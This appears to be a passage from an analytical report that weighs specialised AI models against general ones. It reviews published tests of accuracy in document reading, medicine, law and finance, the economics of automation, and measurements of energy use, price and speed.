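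A specialist model with its own expensive training also risks becoming obsolete. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) gives the example of BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters trained largely on Bloomberg's financial documents. It was more accurate on financial tasks than OpenAI's general model GPT-3, but OpenAI's next general model, GPT-4, outperformed it on specialised financial tasks. GPT-4 used far more computing power, so the result doesn't show that a general model can match a specialist without extra computing power, but customers care about the answers and the price rather than how much computing power each model used. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can at least fine-tune the next version instead.

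### General models as a source of specialists

Drexler revisited the report after GPT-4 came out. He had imagined specialised systems supplying specialised services, but with language models, one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this weakened his argument that a unified system would be needlessly complex. General agents might also be easier to build than he had thought.

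But he still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unified agent would be more valuable than an equally capable group of focused ones. Developers adapt general models to particular tasks through fine-tuning, prompts and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results). He argued that this makes the models cheaper to use and more reliable, so general ability helps developers create specialised products.

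In June 2025, Drexler suggested in his newsletter *AI Prospects* that among many AI systems, even being a generalist becomes a specialised role. This is partly true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because if a general assistant counts as a specialist, every possible market consists of specialists. It is more useful to ask how many systems developers build separately and how much those systems have in common.

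*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) similarly argues that the strongest models are too expensive for the vast majority of tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. It adds that even if the strongest models became much cheaper, custom models might still cost slightly less.

A slight price difference may not justify a custom model, though. Suppose a general model costs $1 per thousand requests and a custom one costs 80 cents. A firm with ten million requests a year saves $2,000 by using the custom model. If both prices fall a hundredfold, it saves $20, which won't cover the cost of maintaining a separate system.

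Tomašev and colleagues also describe how several agents could produce a financial report. One plans the work, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse trends. They point out that agents in such groups may be copies of a single base model, so a buyer may be using four specialised agents that all run on the same model.

Specialist agents also won control of a simulated market in *Economy of Minds* (2026). A program repeatedly revised each agent's written instructions in response to feedback. Agents with few tools and a narrow responsibility tended to repeat the same kinds of mistake, so the program could add precise rules to prevent them, while the generalist's instructions filled up with broad cautions. Because the specialists' advantage came from instructions and tools, it could appear even among agents that run on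 the same model. However, this is only one case study in an artificial market. *Position* (2026), which argues for groups of agents as a route to general AI, concedes that there is still no theoretical proof that they are better overall than single models.

General models can also write specialised software. In *ForgeSystem*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build programs for narrow needs, such as training a particular language model on a particular kind of chip. They propose building such a program whenever its expected benefit over existing software exceeds the expected cost of building, checking and maintaining it. Across thirteen set-ups, the agents' programs for running language models were on average 1.21 times as fast as SGLang, a general-purpose program for the same job. The agents' training software used the hardware 1.05 to 1.33 times as efficiently as the reference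 software. These programs are conventional software, but the same reasoning applies to AI models. If agents make specialised models cheaper to build, they will be worth building for more tasks.

### Market forces that favour human likeness

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from. Because so much of it already exists, training on human examples is often the cheapest way to build a useful system. Systems trained this way tend to have a human manner and a familiar range of abilities, but they don't necessarily process information as humans do.

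Developers who don't need data from humans may produce much less familiar systems. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) quotes Demis Hassabis describing a DeepMind chess program's style as "almost alien". The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer attributed the program's superiority to its not having learned from humans. But a chess program can play itself millions of times, and the rules determine the result of every game. No such rules determine whether a letter has satisfied a customer, so developers can't generate good complaint letters this way.

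Workplaces and software are also designed for people. A system that can read ordinary English, look at a screen and operate a mouse can start work without anyone rebuilding the company's software, and makers of humanoid robots use a similar argument about buildings. This gives buyers a reason to pay for humanlike abilities, at least until workplaces or software change. Tomašev and colleagues describe standard protocols that let AI agents find and use tools and communicate with one another. If an accounting program offers such a connection, a specialised system doesn't need to read its screens.

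Managers may also want to replace a worker without redesigning the job, which Brynjolfsson calls plug-and-play automation. A company can easily test the change by swapping in a machine for one task, leaving the rest of the process alone and comparing the results. Labour is also the largest item in almost every company's budget.

A narrow tool can take over one task, but replacing a whole worker requires a wide range of abilities. Brynjolfsson notes that software may read mammograms better than a radiologist, but the job has 26 other tasks, such as comforting worried patients and planning care with other doctors. In a 2018 study of 950 occupations, he and two colleagues found none in which machine learning could do every task. The study predates today's general models, so its result is out of date, but it still shows why an employer who wants to eliminate an entire job has reason to look for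 a system with broad abilities. Brynjolfsson also grants that narrow technologies tend to fail in unexpected situations, which humanlike intelligence handles better.

Human likeness is the function that buyers of AI companions pay for. Drexler's model allows for such products, and he warned that AI services could include seductive and addictive applications.

An AI companion's likeness to a person can be shallow. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) recounts that Joseph Weizenbaum built the 1960s chatbot ELIZA from scripted prompts to see whether people would attribute intelligence to it. Alan Turing wrote in 1948 that even playing chess against a machine could feel like facing something alive. A companion that holds long conversations on any subject needs a much broader model than ELIZA, but it doesn't need to process language as a human brain does.

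### The Turing Trap and objections to it

Brynjolfsson argues that the market rewards human-like AI too much. He contrasts automation, in which machines do what workers already do, with augmentation, in which machines help people do new things. Automation makes workers easier to replace, so they lose bargaining power, while the owners of the technology gain wealth and political influence. People without power may eventually be unable to change this arrangement, a situation he calls the Turing Trap.

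He thinks automation also creates less value. In one of his thought experiments, the ancient Greeks automate all their work, including herding sheep, making pots and bleeding the sick. They have much more leisure, but no modern medicine or any of the other goods invented since. In another, Jeff Bezos puts robot cashiers in ordinary bookshops, which saves a little money. Amazon instead changed how people find and buy books.

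Markets may still favour automation, because an employer doesn't bear all the social costs of lost jobs. Brynjolfsson adds that researchers like to copy human abilities because they already know that such abilities are possible. American tax law also favours automation. A business with $1 billion in profits and a thousand employees generates payroll and income taxes that an equally profitable business with no employees does not. In 2021, the top federal rate was 37% on income from work and 20% on long-term capital gains.

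If he is right, the most valuable kind of AI won't necessarily spread the furthest. But a machine can replace a worker without resembling one. *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) gives the example of Almon Strowger, a nineteenth-century undertaker who allegedly believed that a telephone operator was sending his calls to her husband, a rival undertaker. He invented an automatic switch, and a job that had once employed over 200,000 Americans almost disappeared. The switch didn't have an operator's range of abilities, and it processed calls differently and looked nothing like a person. The tax incentive doesn't depend on resemblance either, since a company saves payroll tax whatever kind of machine replaces its staff.

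Agrawal and colleagues object that automating one person's skill can augment many other people. London taxi drivers typically studied for three or four years to memorise the city's roads. Digital maps then gave everyone with a phone the same ability. Taxi drivers' wages fell, but with apps such as Uber, almost anyone with a car could do similar work.

They model this with a firm that needs two tasks in equal amounts. Skilled workers do the first task much better than other people, while everyone does the second equally well. Suppose, for illustration, that a skilled worker spends one hour on each task and makes one unit of output, worth at most one unit of pay. An unskilled worker earns 0.4 units elsewhere in the same two hours. An AI system then takes over the first task, so everyone can spend both hours on the second. If splitting the tasks between worker and machine reduces output by 40%,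 and the AI costs 20% of what remains, each worker brings in 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 units.

If workers receive all of that as pay, an unskilled worker gains 0.56 units, and a skilled worker who used to earn the full unit loses 0.04. With two unskilled workers for every skilled one, total pay for the three rises from at most 1.8 units to 2.88. If all the workers were skilled and already earned the full unit, they would all lose. So the outcome depends on whose skill the machine replaces and how many other people can then do the job.

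Gonçalves doubts that there is a clear line between automation and augmentation. Nineteenth-century knitting frames arguably augmented their operators, but they also took work from several other people. In an Amazon warehouse, it is unclear whether the machines augment the workers or the workers augment the machines. He blames the resulting harms more on an economic system that concentrates the wealth from automation than on the goal of imitating people.

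These objections mostly concern the effect on workers. They do not refute the claim that companies like to replace labour without changing their processes, which favours systems that can take over human tasks. But such systems need not be humanlike, as the telephone switch shows, and a company may buy several narrow ones instead of one broad one.

### Many products from a few general models

Barnett's reply and Drexler's update suggest an outcome between a separate system for every task and a few general models for everything. A few companies train general models, and many others turn them into specialised products. These products can be narrow in use and cheap to run even when they are built from the same general model.

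The differences from the two extremes should be visible in how companies build products and what happens when a general model has a flaw:

| | Separate systems | Many products, few ancestors | A few general models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Trained from scratch for each task | Adapted from a shared model | The same for many tasks |
| Adding a task | Build a new system | Fine-tune or shrink an existing model | Write new instructions or connect new tools |
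| A flaw in a general model | Has no direct effect | May appear in many products | May appear wherever firms use the model |

Some products fall between the last two columns. Hasan and colleagues describe Debrief, a tool that gives financial advisers at Morgan Stanley a summary, a draft email and updated client records about forty seconds after a client meeting, work that used to take thirty minutes. At the payments company Klarna, a customer-service chatbot handled 2.3 million chats in one month of early 2024, the work of 700 human agents. Both products combine general models with the company's own data, rules and checks. Users see a specialised tool, but unless the developer has changed the general model's parameters, most of the tool's ability comes from a system that other companies use for other tasks.

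The number of systems depends on what one counts. A company might have forty AI products that run on twelve sets of parameters, all derived from two general models. A buyer choosing between products would count forty systems, an engineer who updates the models would count twelve, and someone worried about inherited flaws would count two.

Drexler wanted separate services to check one another independently, but services derived from the same model may miss the same errors. Tomašev and colleagues see a benefit in similarity, since copies of one model may be less likely to have conflicting aims.

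Falling costs could push the market towards either general models or specialised systems. If general models become cheap enough to run, companies may stop fine-tuning and shrinking them for particular tasks. If AI agents make it cheap to build and maintain software from scratch, more companies may have their own specialised systems. A single company may also use both. A bank could score payments with decision trees it trained itself, read invoices with a fine-tuned language model, and let its staff draft letters with an ordinary chatbot.

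## Head-to-head tests of accuracy

Small models fine-tuned for one well-defined job have beaten some of the strongest general models of their time, but several commercial products for doctors and lawyers have lost to general models. These results differ partly because the tasks differ and partly because of how researchers set up the tests.

### What makes a comparison fair

In a fair test, both systems have equal access to examples and background information. A specialised model has usually learned from many solved cases, so a general model that gets only a short instruction starts at a disadvantage. In the Coinbase fraud test, general models lost at first but won once the researchers gave them more information.

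Tests should use current baselines (the systems a new one has to beat). Developers release new general models every few months, and most of those in the tests below already have successors. Newer releases don't always give general models an advantage, because developers can also rebuild specialists on them.

Who chose the test also matters. A company that designs its own can favour its product without meaning to, for example by collecting the kinds of documents its customers send. A good test also includes inputs unlike those the system learned from, known as cases outside the training distribution. A model trained on one hospital's records may do well on more records from that hospital and badly elsewhere. A common concern with general models is what researchers call contamination. These models learn from so much of the internet that their training data may already include a published test's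 questions and answers.

### Small models tuned for one job

One of the clearest recent wins for a specialised system is in reading documents. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes two small models that turn images of pages into text, mainly in Brazilian Portuguese. The researchers, at the company Dharma-AI, collected 39,680 pages, including forms, tables, handwriting and poor scans. Three large general models transcribed them, and people checked a sample. The team then fine-tuned several small open models on these pages. A second round of training made the models more likely to produce the better of two transcriptions. This was meant to reduce looping, in which a model repeats the same words until it reaches its length limit.

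Of the test's 496 items, 413 came from existing collections of printed and handwritten Portuguese. The other 83 were mostly legal documents that the company gathered itself. The score is the average of two measures, one based on wrong characters and the other on matching runs of words. If a model reads "ação" as "acao", two of the four characters are wrong on the first measure and the whole word is wrong on the second.

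| Model | Kind of system | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DharmaOCR Full, 7 billion parameters | Tuned for Portuguese documents | 0.925 |
| DharmaOCR Lite, 3 billion parameters | Tuned for Portuguese documents | 0.911 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Small general model | 0.839 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Large general model | 0.833 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | Document reader | 0.823 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Large general model | 0.820 |
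| GPT-5.4 | Large general model | 0.750 |
| GLM-OCR | Document reader | 0.710 |
| Google Document AI | Commercial document reader | 0.640 |
| Amazon Textract | Commercial document reader | 0.618 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | Document reader | 0.196 |

The document readers not tuned for Portuguese all scored below Claude Opus 4.6, most of them far below. Being built to read documents was therefore not enough to beat it, and the advantage came from training on this language and these kinds of page. DharmaOCR Full is a further-tuned version of olmOCR, which other developers had made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When Cardoso and colleagues tuned the Qwen model directly, it scored 0.906. When they tuned olmOCR instead, it scored 0.927 before they compressed it to make it cheaper to run. Training on documents in general apparently did little for Portuguese by itself, but it gave the later training a better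 start.

The study's comparison is reasonably fair. The general models were current in April 2026, and most of the test items came from outside the company. Cardoso and colleagues state in one passage that the test set played no part in choosing the models, but elsewhere they describe choosing training settings and the final models partly by their scores on it. This selection probably made little difference, since the four tuned versions of olmOCR all scored between 0.925 and 0.928. A more serious problem is that DharmaOCR was trained on tens of thousands of similar pages, while the large general models had no such tuning. The test also covers only one language. Cardoso and colleagues warn that small models tuned for reading documents can get worse when the kind of document changes, and DeepSeek-OCR's score may be an example.

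A system can specialise in a place as well as a task. In *Multimodality as Supervision*, Singh, Garjani and colleagues (2026) train vision models for the single building where a device such as a household robot would work. The device first moves around the building, collecting images and other measurements, such as depth. The model learns without labels by predicting one kind of measurement from another. The researchers then fine-tune it on a small set of labelled images from other buildings, for tasks such as marking which parts of an image belong to which object, and test it in the first building.

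With only the device's own sensors, this training closed almost half the gap between a model with no earlier training and one with full labels. But the model did worse than DINOv2, a general vision model trained on a very large collection of internet images. The researchers then also trained their model to predict the internal outputs of general networks, a form of distillation. This version beat all the networks it had learned from, at least in that building.

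The general models were fine-tuned on the same labelled images, which makes this comparison fairer than many. Only the specialist had seen the test building, but a real household robot would have that advantage too. The baselines are older models, including CLIP from 2021 and DINOv2 from 2023. When the researchers varied the source of the training images but kept their number fixed, they found a trade-off between performing well in the test building and performing well in others. A firm that sells the same robot to thousands of homes would have to repeat the training in each one to get the benefit.

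The third example is much weaker. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing* (Manoharan, Nallusamy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at PayPal to check transcripts of an automated debt-collection agent against company rules. The system uses Llama 3.1 8B, an open general model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 219 examples. The model fills in 18 fields for each transcript, such as whether the agent identified itself as an AI and whether it threatened the customer. Rule-based code then corrects some of the answers. Compliance experts reviewed the output for 53 new transcripts and found nine errors, for an overall accuracy of 83%.

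The Disposition field shows whether the call's outcome was recorded correctly. The model answered "Pass" for all 53 transcripts, including the five that should have been "Fail", and still scored 90.6% on that field. About a third of the training examples had wrongly recorded outcomes, which evidently wasn't enough for the model to learn to recognise them.

The system got the AI disclosure right every time, but this only shows that a text search works. Rule-based code searches each transcript for the exact required phrase and always overrides the model on this field. Manoharan and colleagues instead credit 20 invented near-misses that they added to the training data, such as an agent calling itself "automated" instead of an AI.

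The study can't show whether small tuned models are more or less accurate than frontier models, the most capable general models available. The researchers conclude that the small models can match frontier models' accuracy, but they compared the two only on cost and speed, and give no frontier model's accuracy on the same transcripts. The experts may also have been more lenient because they judged answers they could already see instead of filling in the fields themselves. All 53 transcripts came from one company's system, and with so few, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. The study does show that a few hundred examples can produce a usable checker for some fields.

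### Medical products and medical models

Comparisons of medical products have given opposite results. *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* (Freudenberg, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-5 Thinking with two medical systems, OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, which look up medical sources before answering. Seven specialists from German university hospitals ranked the systems' treatment plans for 20 invented patient cases without knowing which system wrote each plan. ChatGPT came first in 135 of 140 rankings. On five-point scales for qualities such as safety and adherence to guidelines, it averaged 4.2 to 4.4, while the medical systems averaged 2.3 to 2.9.

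All the systems got the same prompt, and a German medical society's commission, not a vendor, initiated the study. But ChatGPT's answers averaged 927 words, against 419 for Prof. Valmed and 322 for OpenEvidence, and some of its lead may come from the extra detail. The researchers removed citations to hide which system was which, so the specialists couldn't check the sources. They queried the systems in August and September 2025, so the result may not hold for current versions.

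OpenEvidence did much better in a larger study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The study used 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence, and 149 American doctors compared pairs of anonymous answers to questions in their own specialty. The main measure was the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21. Many comparisons were ties. For example, when doctors compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 on accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 15% of the time, and otherwise rated them about equal.

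The general models were current and could search the web, and the answers from Claude and Gemini were about as long as OpenEvidence's. But OpenEvidence, which won, supplied the questions and ran the survey, and only about 1% of the 12,000 doctors it emailed completed it. Feng and colleagues, who have no affiliation with the company, fixed their analysis in advance. They also tried questions from HealthBench, a public test made by OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT. OpenEvidence still won on these, but its accuracy score fell to +14.

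*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone that found the opposite. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat OpenEvidence and another medical product, UpToDate Expert AI, on 500 questions from HealthBench and MedQA, a test based on licensing exams. Peer reviewers objected that general models had trained on the answers. The team then added 100 real questions from doctors and had 12 doctors grade the responses, and the general models won again. OpenEvidence has demanded a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. Oermann stands by the results and says the team disclosed its interests as the journal requires.

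According to Feng and colleagues, those 100 questions came from an organisation's own version of ChatGPT. Each kind of system therefore did better on questions that doctors had chosen to ask it. Doctors may well use the two kinds of system for different things. Adam Rodman, a doctor interviewed by Spichak, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model. If many doctors do the same, both results could be right.

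The studies disagree even on HealthBench, which both used. Oermann's team used AI models to grade the answers, while Feng's used doctors. When Feng and colleagues had AI models repeat the doctors' comparisons, the models usually agreed about which system was best but differed on the rest of the ranking, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. The two teams also tested different versions of the general models, so the graders may not explain the whole difference.

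These products combine a language model with search tools and instructions, so the tests can't isolate the effect of medical training. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared medical models with the general models they came from. Medical training helped a model of a given size, but the best general models still did better. Models were scored by win rate, which is roughly the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. Google's MedGemma 27B scored 0.502, against 0.461 for the general Gemma 3 27B. In a smaller pair from the same family, the medical model scored 0.378 and the general one 0.321. The general Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.663.

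Other tests show that medical fine-tuning doesn't always help, even within its intended field. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions about scientific articles. Most medical models did about as well as their general counterparts, and the only statistically significant difference favoured a general model, Qwen3-8B, over the medical II-Medical-8B.

Contamination may also inflate some medical models' scores. On the established question sets in *From Small to Large* (2026), MedGemma 27B beat two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3. But on *LiveMedBench* (2026), which is meant to exclude questions that models have already seen, it scored 5.9%, while GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another general model, did little better than MedGemma, at 6.4%. The tests also use different grading methods, so contamination is only one possible explanation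 for MedGemma's low score.

The procedure a model follows can matter more than its training. In *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent*, Bayeshi, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) tested a medical model with 7 billion parameters made by their own company, John Snow Labs. It averaged 88% on standard medical tests but correctly diagnosed only 24% of 915 difficult cases. The researchers then had the model follow fixed steps: list the facts of the case, find relevant literature, propose a few diagnoses, compare each with exact quotations from the facts, and pick one. Software discarded any quotation that didn't match. Accuracy rose to 60%, over 9 percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

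The same model scored only 24% by itself, so its medical training can't account for the lead. Bayeshi and colleagues add that a similar procedure can also correct some of the frontier models' failures. A fair test would give every model the same procedure and literature, and would be run by someone other than the company that makes the winner.

### Legal research tools

Lawyers once had a clear reason to avoid general chatbots. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) reported that legal research products made things up in at least one in six test queries, while general chatbots had done so in 58% to 82% of legal queries in an earlier study. ChatGPT could search the web by July 2025, when the evaluation company Vals AI collected answers for its own test.

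That test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), used 200 research questions from American law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, the same as the average of three legal products. The legal products scored 6 points higher for citing relevant and valid sources. Most participants, though not ChatGPT, did worse when a question involved the laws of more than one jurisdiction.

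Law firms wrote the questions and the vendors never saw them, which strengthens the test. But vendors could withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. The published average may therefore overstate the accuracy of legal products. On the other hand, the test didn't use the special workflows that some products offer, which may have lowered their scores.

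Tools from two of the biggest names in legal research did worse on a test with yes-or-no answers. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked 1,647 questions about state unemployment insurance law, such as whether a state lets officials deduct overpaid food benefits from unemployment payments. Westlaw's AI survey tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%. Always answering yes would have scored 50%. The best general model in an earlier study, with a tool for retrieving legal texts, scored 66% or 70%, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

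But a different specialised tool, STARA, scored 83%. It breaks up a state's legal code while keeping track of how the sections fit together, adds the definitions and cross-references each provision depends on, and has a language model decide which provisions are relevant. Its specialisation is mostly in how it prepares the text. Lexis+ AI's errors were usually missed laws, while Westlaw's tool reported many laws that didn't exist.

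The comparison favours STARA in several ways. Some of the researchers had helped to create it, and the team chose keyword filters to suit groups of questions. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters, so they had to shorten the background information they gave it. The general model was from an older generation. The researchers also checked STARA's apparent errors, found that government lawyers had missed some laws when compiling the answers, and raised its score from 83% to 92%. They didn't check the other systems' errors in the same way, so only the 83% is comparable with the other scores. The finding that Westlaw and Lexis did worse than an old general model is more convincing, since nobody involved had an obvious reason to favour that model.

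### BloombergGPT and later comparisons

The best-known example of a specialist model losing to a general one is now dated. BloombergGPT beat several open general models on financial tasks but did worse than GPT-4, which had used far more computing power. Bloomberg published its model in March 2023, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4, so the favourable comparison with open models was out of date almost immediately.

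Later financial systems have often relied on existing general models. PayPal's team started with Llama and needed only a few hundred examples. In the Coinbase test, Tan and colleagues did not fine-tune the general models. They were testing their own method, so others need to confirm that win. They did retrain the specialised classifier to help it keep up, whereas BloombergGPT was not retrained for its comparison with GPT-4.

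One study compared language models with specialised database methods that are not language models. Before a database program runs a query, it estimates how many rows the query will produce, which helps it choose the fastest way to find them. Specialised estimators use statistics about the data or patterns in past queries. In *Can Large Language Models be a Cardinality Estimator?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned language models to write the number as text. The language models were more accurate than the specialised estimators in almost all settings, including on queries and databases unlike those in their training.

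However, the prompts gave the language models the specialised estimators' answers. In one example, the prompt included an estimate of 79,851 rows from the database program Postgres and one of 90,498 from other estimators. If the language model's answer differed wildly from these, the system asked it to try again. The specialised estimators got no such help. The study therefore compares specialised estimators with a combination of those estimators and a language model, and fine-tuning had made the language model a special-purpose system too.

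### Which tasks favour each side

Specialised models have an advantage when the output format is fixed and labels are plentiful, as in reading Portuguese documents. The labels need not come from people, since DharmaOCR learned mostly from general models' transcriptions. But developers need a good starting model as well as good examples. The same tuning raised Gemma 3 4B from 0.214 to 0.654 on the Portuguese test, still well below Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

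Rare cases are harder for specialist models. If a certain kind of failure occurs once in 2,000 transcripts, a training set of 10,000 will contain about five examples of it. A general model may have learned about such cases from other data, although none of these studies tests that directly. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to performance on rare cases, as PayPal's Disposition field shows, so a buyer would learn more from the share of failures each system caught.

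Changing requirements also usually favour general models, because an instruction can be rewritten in minutes, while a fine-tuned model may need new examples and more training. Many of the specialised database estimators likewise need retraining when the data changes. If the requirement is completely explicit, ordinary code may be better than either kind of model. For example, a company that changes the exact words its agent must say can update a text search for them by editing one line.

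Specialised products do best where answers depend on well-chosen sources. OpenEvidence's largest lead over the general models was in source quality, and the legal products beat ChatGPT on citations but only matched it on accuracy. General models look stronger when a question needs a long explanation or draws on several areas at once, as with the breast cancer plans and the questions that crossed state lines. But a specialised product can handle a very large task if the task always has the same structure. STARA did well across all fifty states because its developers knew in advance that every question would require searching the same kind of legal code.

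## Measurements of energy, price and speed

When a specialised model and a general one are about equally accurate, a buyer can choose whichever costs less or answers faster. Specialised models usually cost less per use, often by a factor of five or more. But they cost money to build and maintain, and their advantage shrinks when their hardware is idle or general models get cheaper.

### Energy per use

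In *Power Hungry Processing*, Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2024) made the first systematic comparison of the energy that specialised and multi-purpose models use during inference. They tested 88 models on ten tasks. For each task, they chose eight of the most downloaded task-specific models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. They ran each model on 1,000 inputs from each of three datasets, one input at a time, and repeated every run ten times. Software recorded the electricity that the server's processors and memory used.

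| Task | Average energy per 1,000 uses, task-specific models (kWh) |
|---|---|
| Classifying text | 0.002 |
| Finding the answer to a question in a text | 0.003 |
| Classifying images | 0.007 |
| Generating text (ten tokens) | 0.047 |
| Summarising text | 0.049 |
| Generating images | 2.907 |

Generating images used over 1,400 times as much energy as classifying text, so the choice of task can affect energy use more than the choice of model.

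The researchers then ran eight multi-purpose models, with 222 million to 11 billion parameters, on three of the tasks. To answer 1,000 science questions, the most efficient specialised models emitted 0.3 grams of carbon dioxide and the multi-purpose models about 10 grams. All the tests used the same electricity supply, so energy use differed by roughly the same ratio. When classifying text, one specialised model emitted 0.32 grams per 1,000 uses, and two of the larger multi-purpose models emitted 2.66 and 4.67 grams, about 8 and 15 times as much.

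Some of this gap comes from size, since many of the multi-purpose models were much larger. But a specialised question-answering model with roughly 340 million parameters emitted 0.70 grams, while multi-purpose models with 222 million and 559 million parameters each emitted over three times as much. Luccioni and colleagues explain that a specialised classifier only chooses between a few labels, while a multi-purpose model has to generate the word "positive" or "negative" from its entire vocabulary. For summarising, where both kinds of model generate text, the gap was smaller and seemed to come mostly from size.

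In classifying text, the multi-purpose models were more accurate on average than the specialised ones, and specialised models of similar size varied widely in accuracy. A buyer who picked a specialised model only for its low energy use could easily have ended up with an inaccurate one.

Training one model for many tasks can take less energy than training many separate models, but heavy use can reverse the saving. Training and fine-tuning the largest BLOOMz model, one of the multi-purpose models in the study, took about 59,000 kWh. The model would use that much energy again in about 590 million inferences, which a popular product can reach within months.

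These early results come from multi-purpose models that are small and old by current standards, and companies usually process many requests together instead of one at a time. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured the effect of serving several users at once on Nvidia's B300, a recent chip. A small general model used 994 millijoules per token with one user and 347 with sixteen, although each of the sixteen waited about three times as long. A provider with many customers can therefore reduce the energy that a general model wastes on a simple task.

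### Energy per completed task

A model that uses little energy per step may still use more in total if it often fails and has to start again. Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, therefore compared models by the energy they need to complete a task successfully. They studied agents, which carry out a task in many steps. Suppose a model uses energy r per step and gets each step right with probability ρ, and one wrong step spoils the attempt. An attempt at a task of L steps then uses rL and succeeds with probability ρ^L, so the average energy per completed task is

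rL / ρ^L

For example, suppose a small model is right 95% of the time at each step and a large one 99% of the time, and the small one uses a tenth of the energy. In a 20-step task, the small model succeeds in 36% of attempts and the large one in 82%. The small model still uses less energy per completed task, but its advantage falls from a factor of ten to about four. The two models use the same energy per completed task when the number of steps is ln(10) / ln(0.99/0.95), or about 56, and the large model uses less for longer tasks.

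In October 2026 the researchers tested this with 15 general models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. In the easier of two artificial tasks, each model kept a running total of a customer's order. At 20 steps, a model with 3 billion parameters used about a tenth as much energy per completed task as the largest model. At 100 steps, a model with 1.7 billion parameters used almost four times as much as one with 8 billion. In the harder task, changing orders with software tools, the largest model used the least energy once tasks exceeded 50 to 60 steps. The formula predicted 72 of the 88 points at which two models swapped ranks on energy use to within the margin of error, but the researchers had fitted it to the same runs. Each model attempted each task only 15 times, and the energy figures cover only the graphics card.

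The study compared small and large general models but no specialist ones. Its formula can also be used to estimate what fine-tuning could achieve. If fine-tuning raised the small model's reliability from 95% to 98% per step, the two models would use equal energy at about 227 steps instead of 56. Reliability matters even more when a mistake cannot be undone, as with some payments. For a 90% chance of success at the first attempt, a model that is right 95% of the time per step can take only two steps, while one that is right 99% of the time can take ten.

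### Small models inside agents

Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia argued in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that small models should do most of the work inside agents. They defined a small language model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device and answers a single user fast enough to be useful, which in 2025 meant roughly fewer than 10 billion parameters. Agents break a job into repetitive parts, such as choosing a software tool or filling in a form, and developers already write long prompts to confine a general model to each part. The researchers proposed fine-tuning small models for these parts and calling a large model only when the agent needs open conversation or general reasoning.

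"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" contains no new measurements. Its best-known figure, that a model with 7 billion parameters runs with 10 to 30 times less delay, energy and computation than one with 70 to 175 billion, comes from other publications and does not cover prices. The paper also estimates how many of the calls to large models small ones could take over in three existing agents: 60% in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator, which automates office processes, and 70% in Cradle, which operates computer programs by looking at the screen. The researchers based these estimates on what each agent does and did not test them by replacing any calls.

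Even if the estimates are right, an agent's total cost would fall by much less than a factor of 10 to 30. If all calls cost the same and 60% of them move to a model that is 20 times cheaper, the total falls to 0.4 + 0.6/20, or 43% of what it was. The calls that don't move are also likely to be the most expensive ones, which would make the saving smaller.

Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, tested one such replacement. When a home-care agency needs someone to cover a shift, an AI agent decides whether to contact each of the agency's carers, which can take up to 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Wang fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 11,621 of the agent's recorded decisions.

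At list prices, GPT-5.4-nano cost about $1.90 to $7.70 per 1,000 decisions. The lower figure applies when OpenAI discounts prompt text it has recently processed. The tuned model would cost about $0.19 to $0.38 on rented chips in constant use. Its median response took 2.9 seconds, compared with 7.1 seconds for GPT-5.4-nano. A professional scheduler judged a sample of decisions without knowing which model had made them. Where the models disagreed, the scheduler sided with the tuned model 48 times and with GPT-5.4-nano 29 times. However, the tuned model approved 27% of the carers the scheduler would have rejected, compared with 20% for GPT-5.4-nano.

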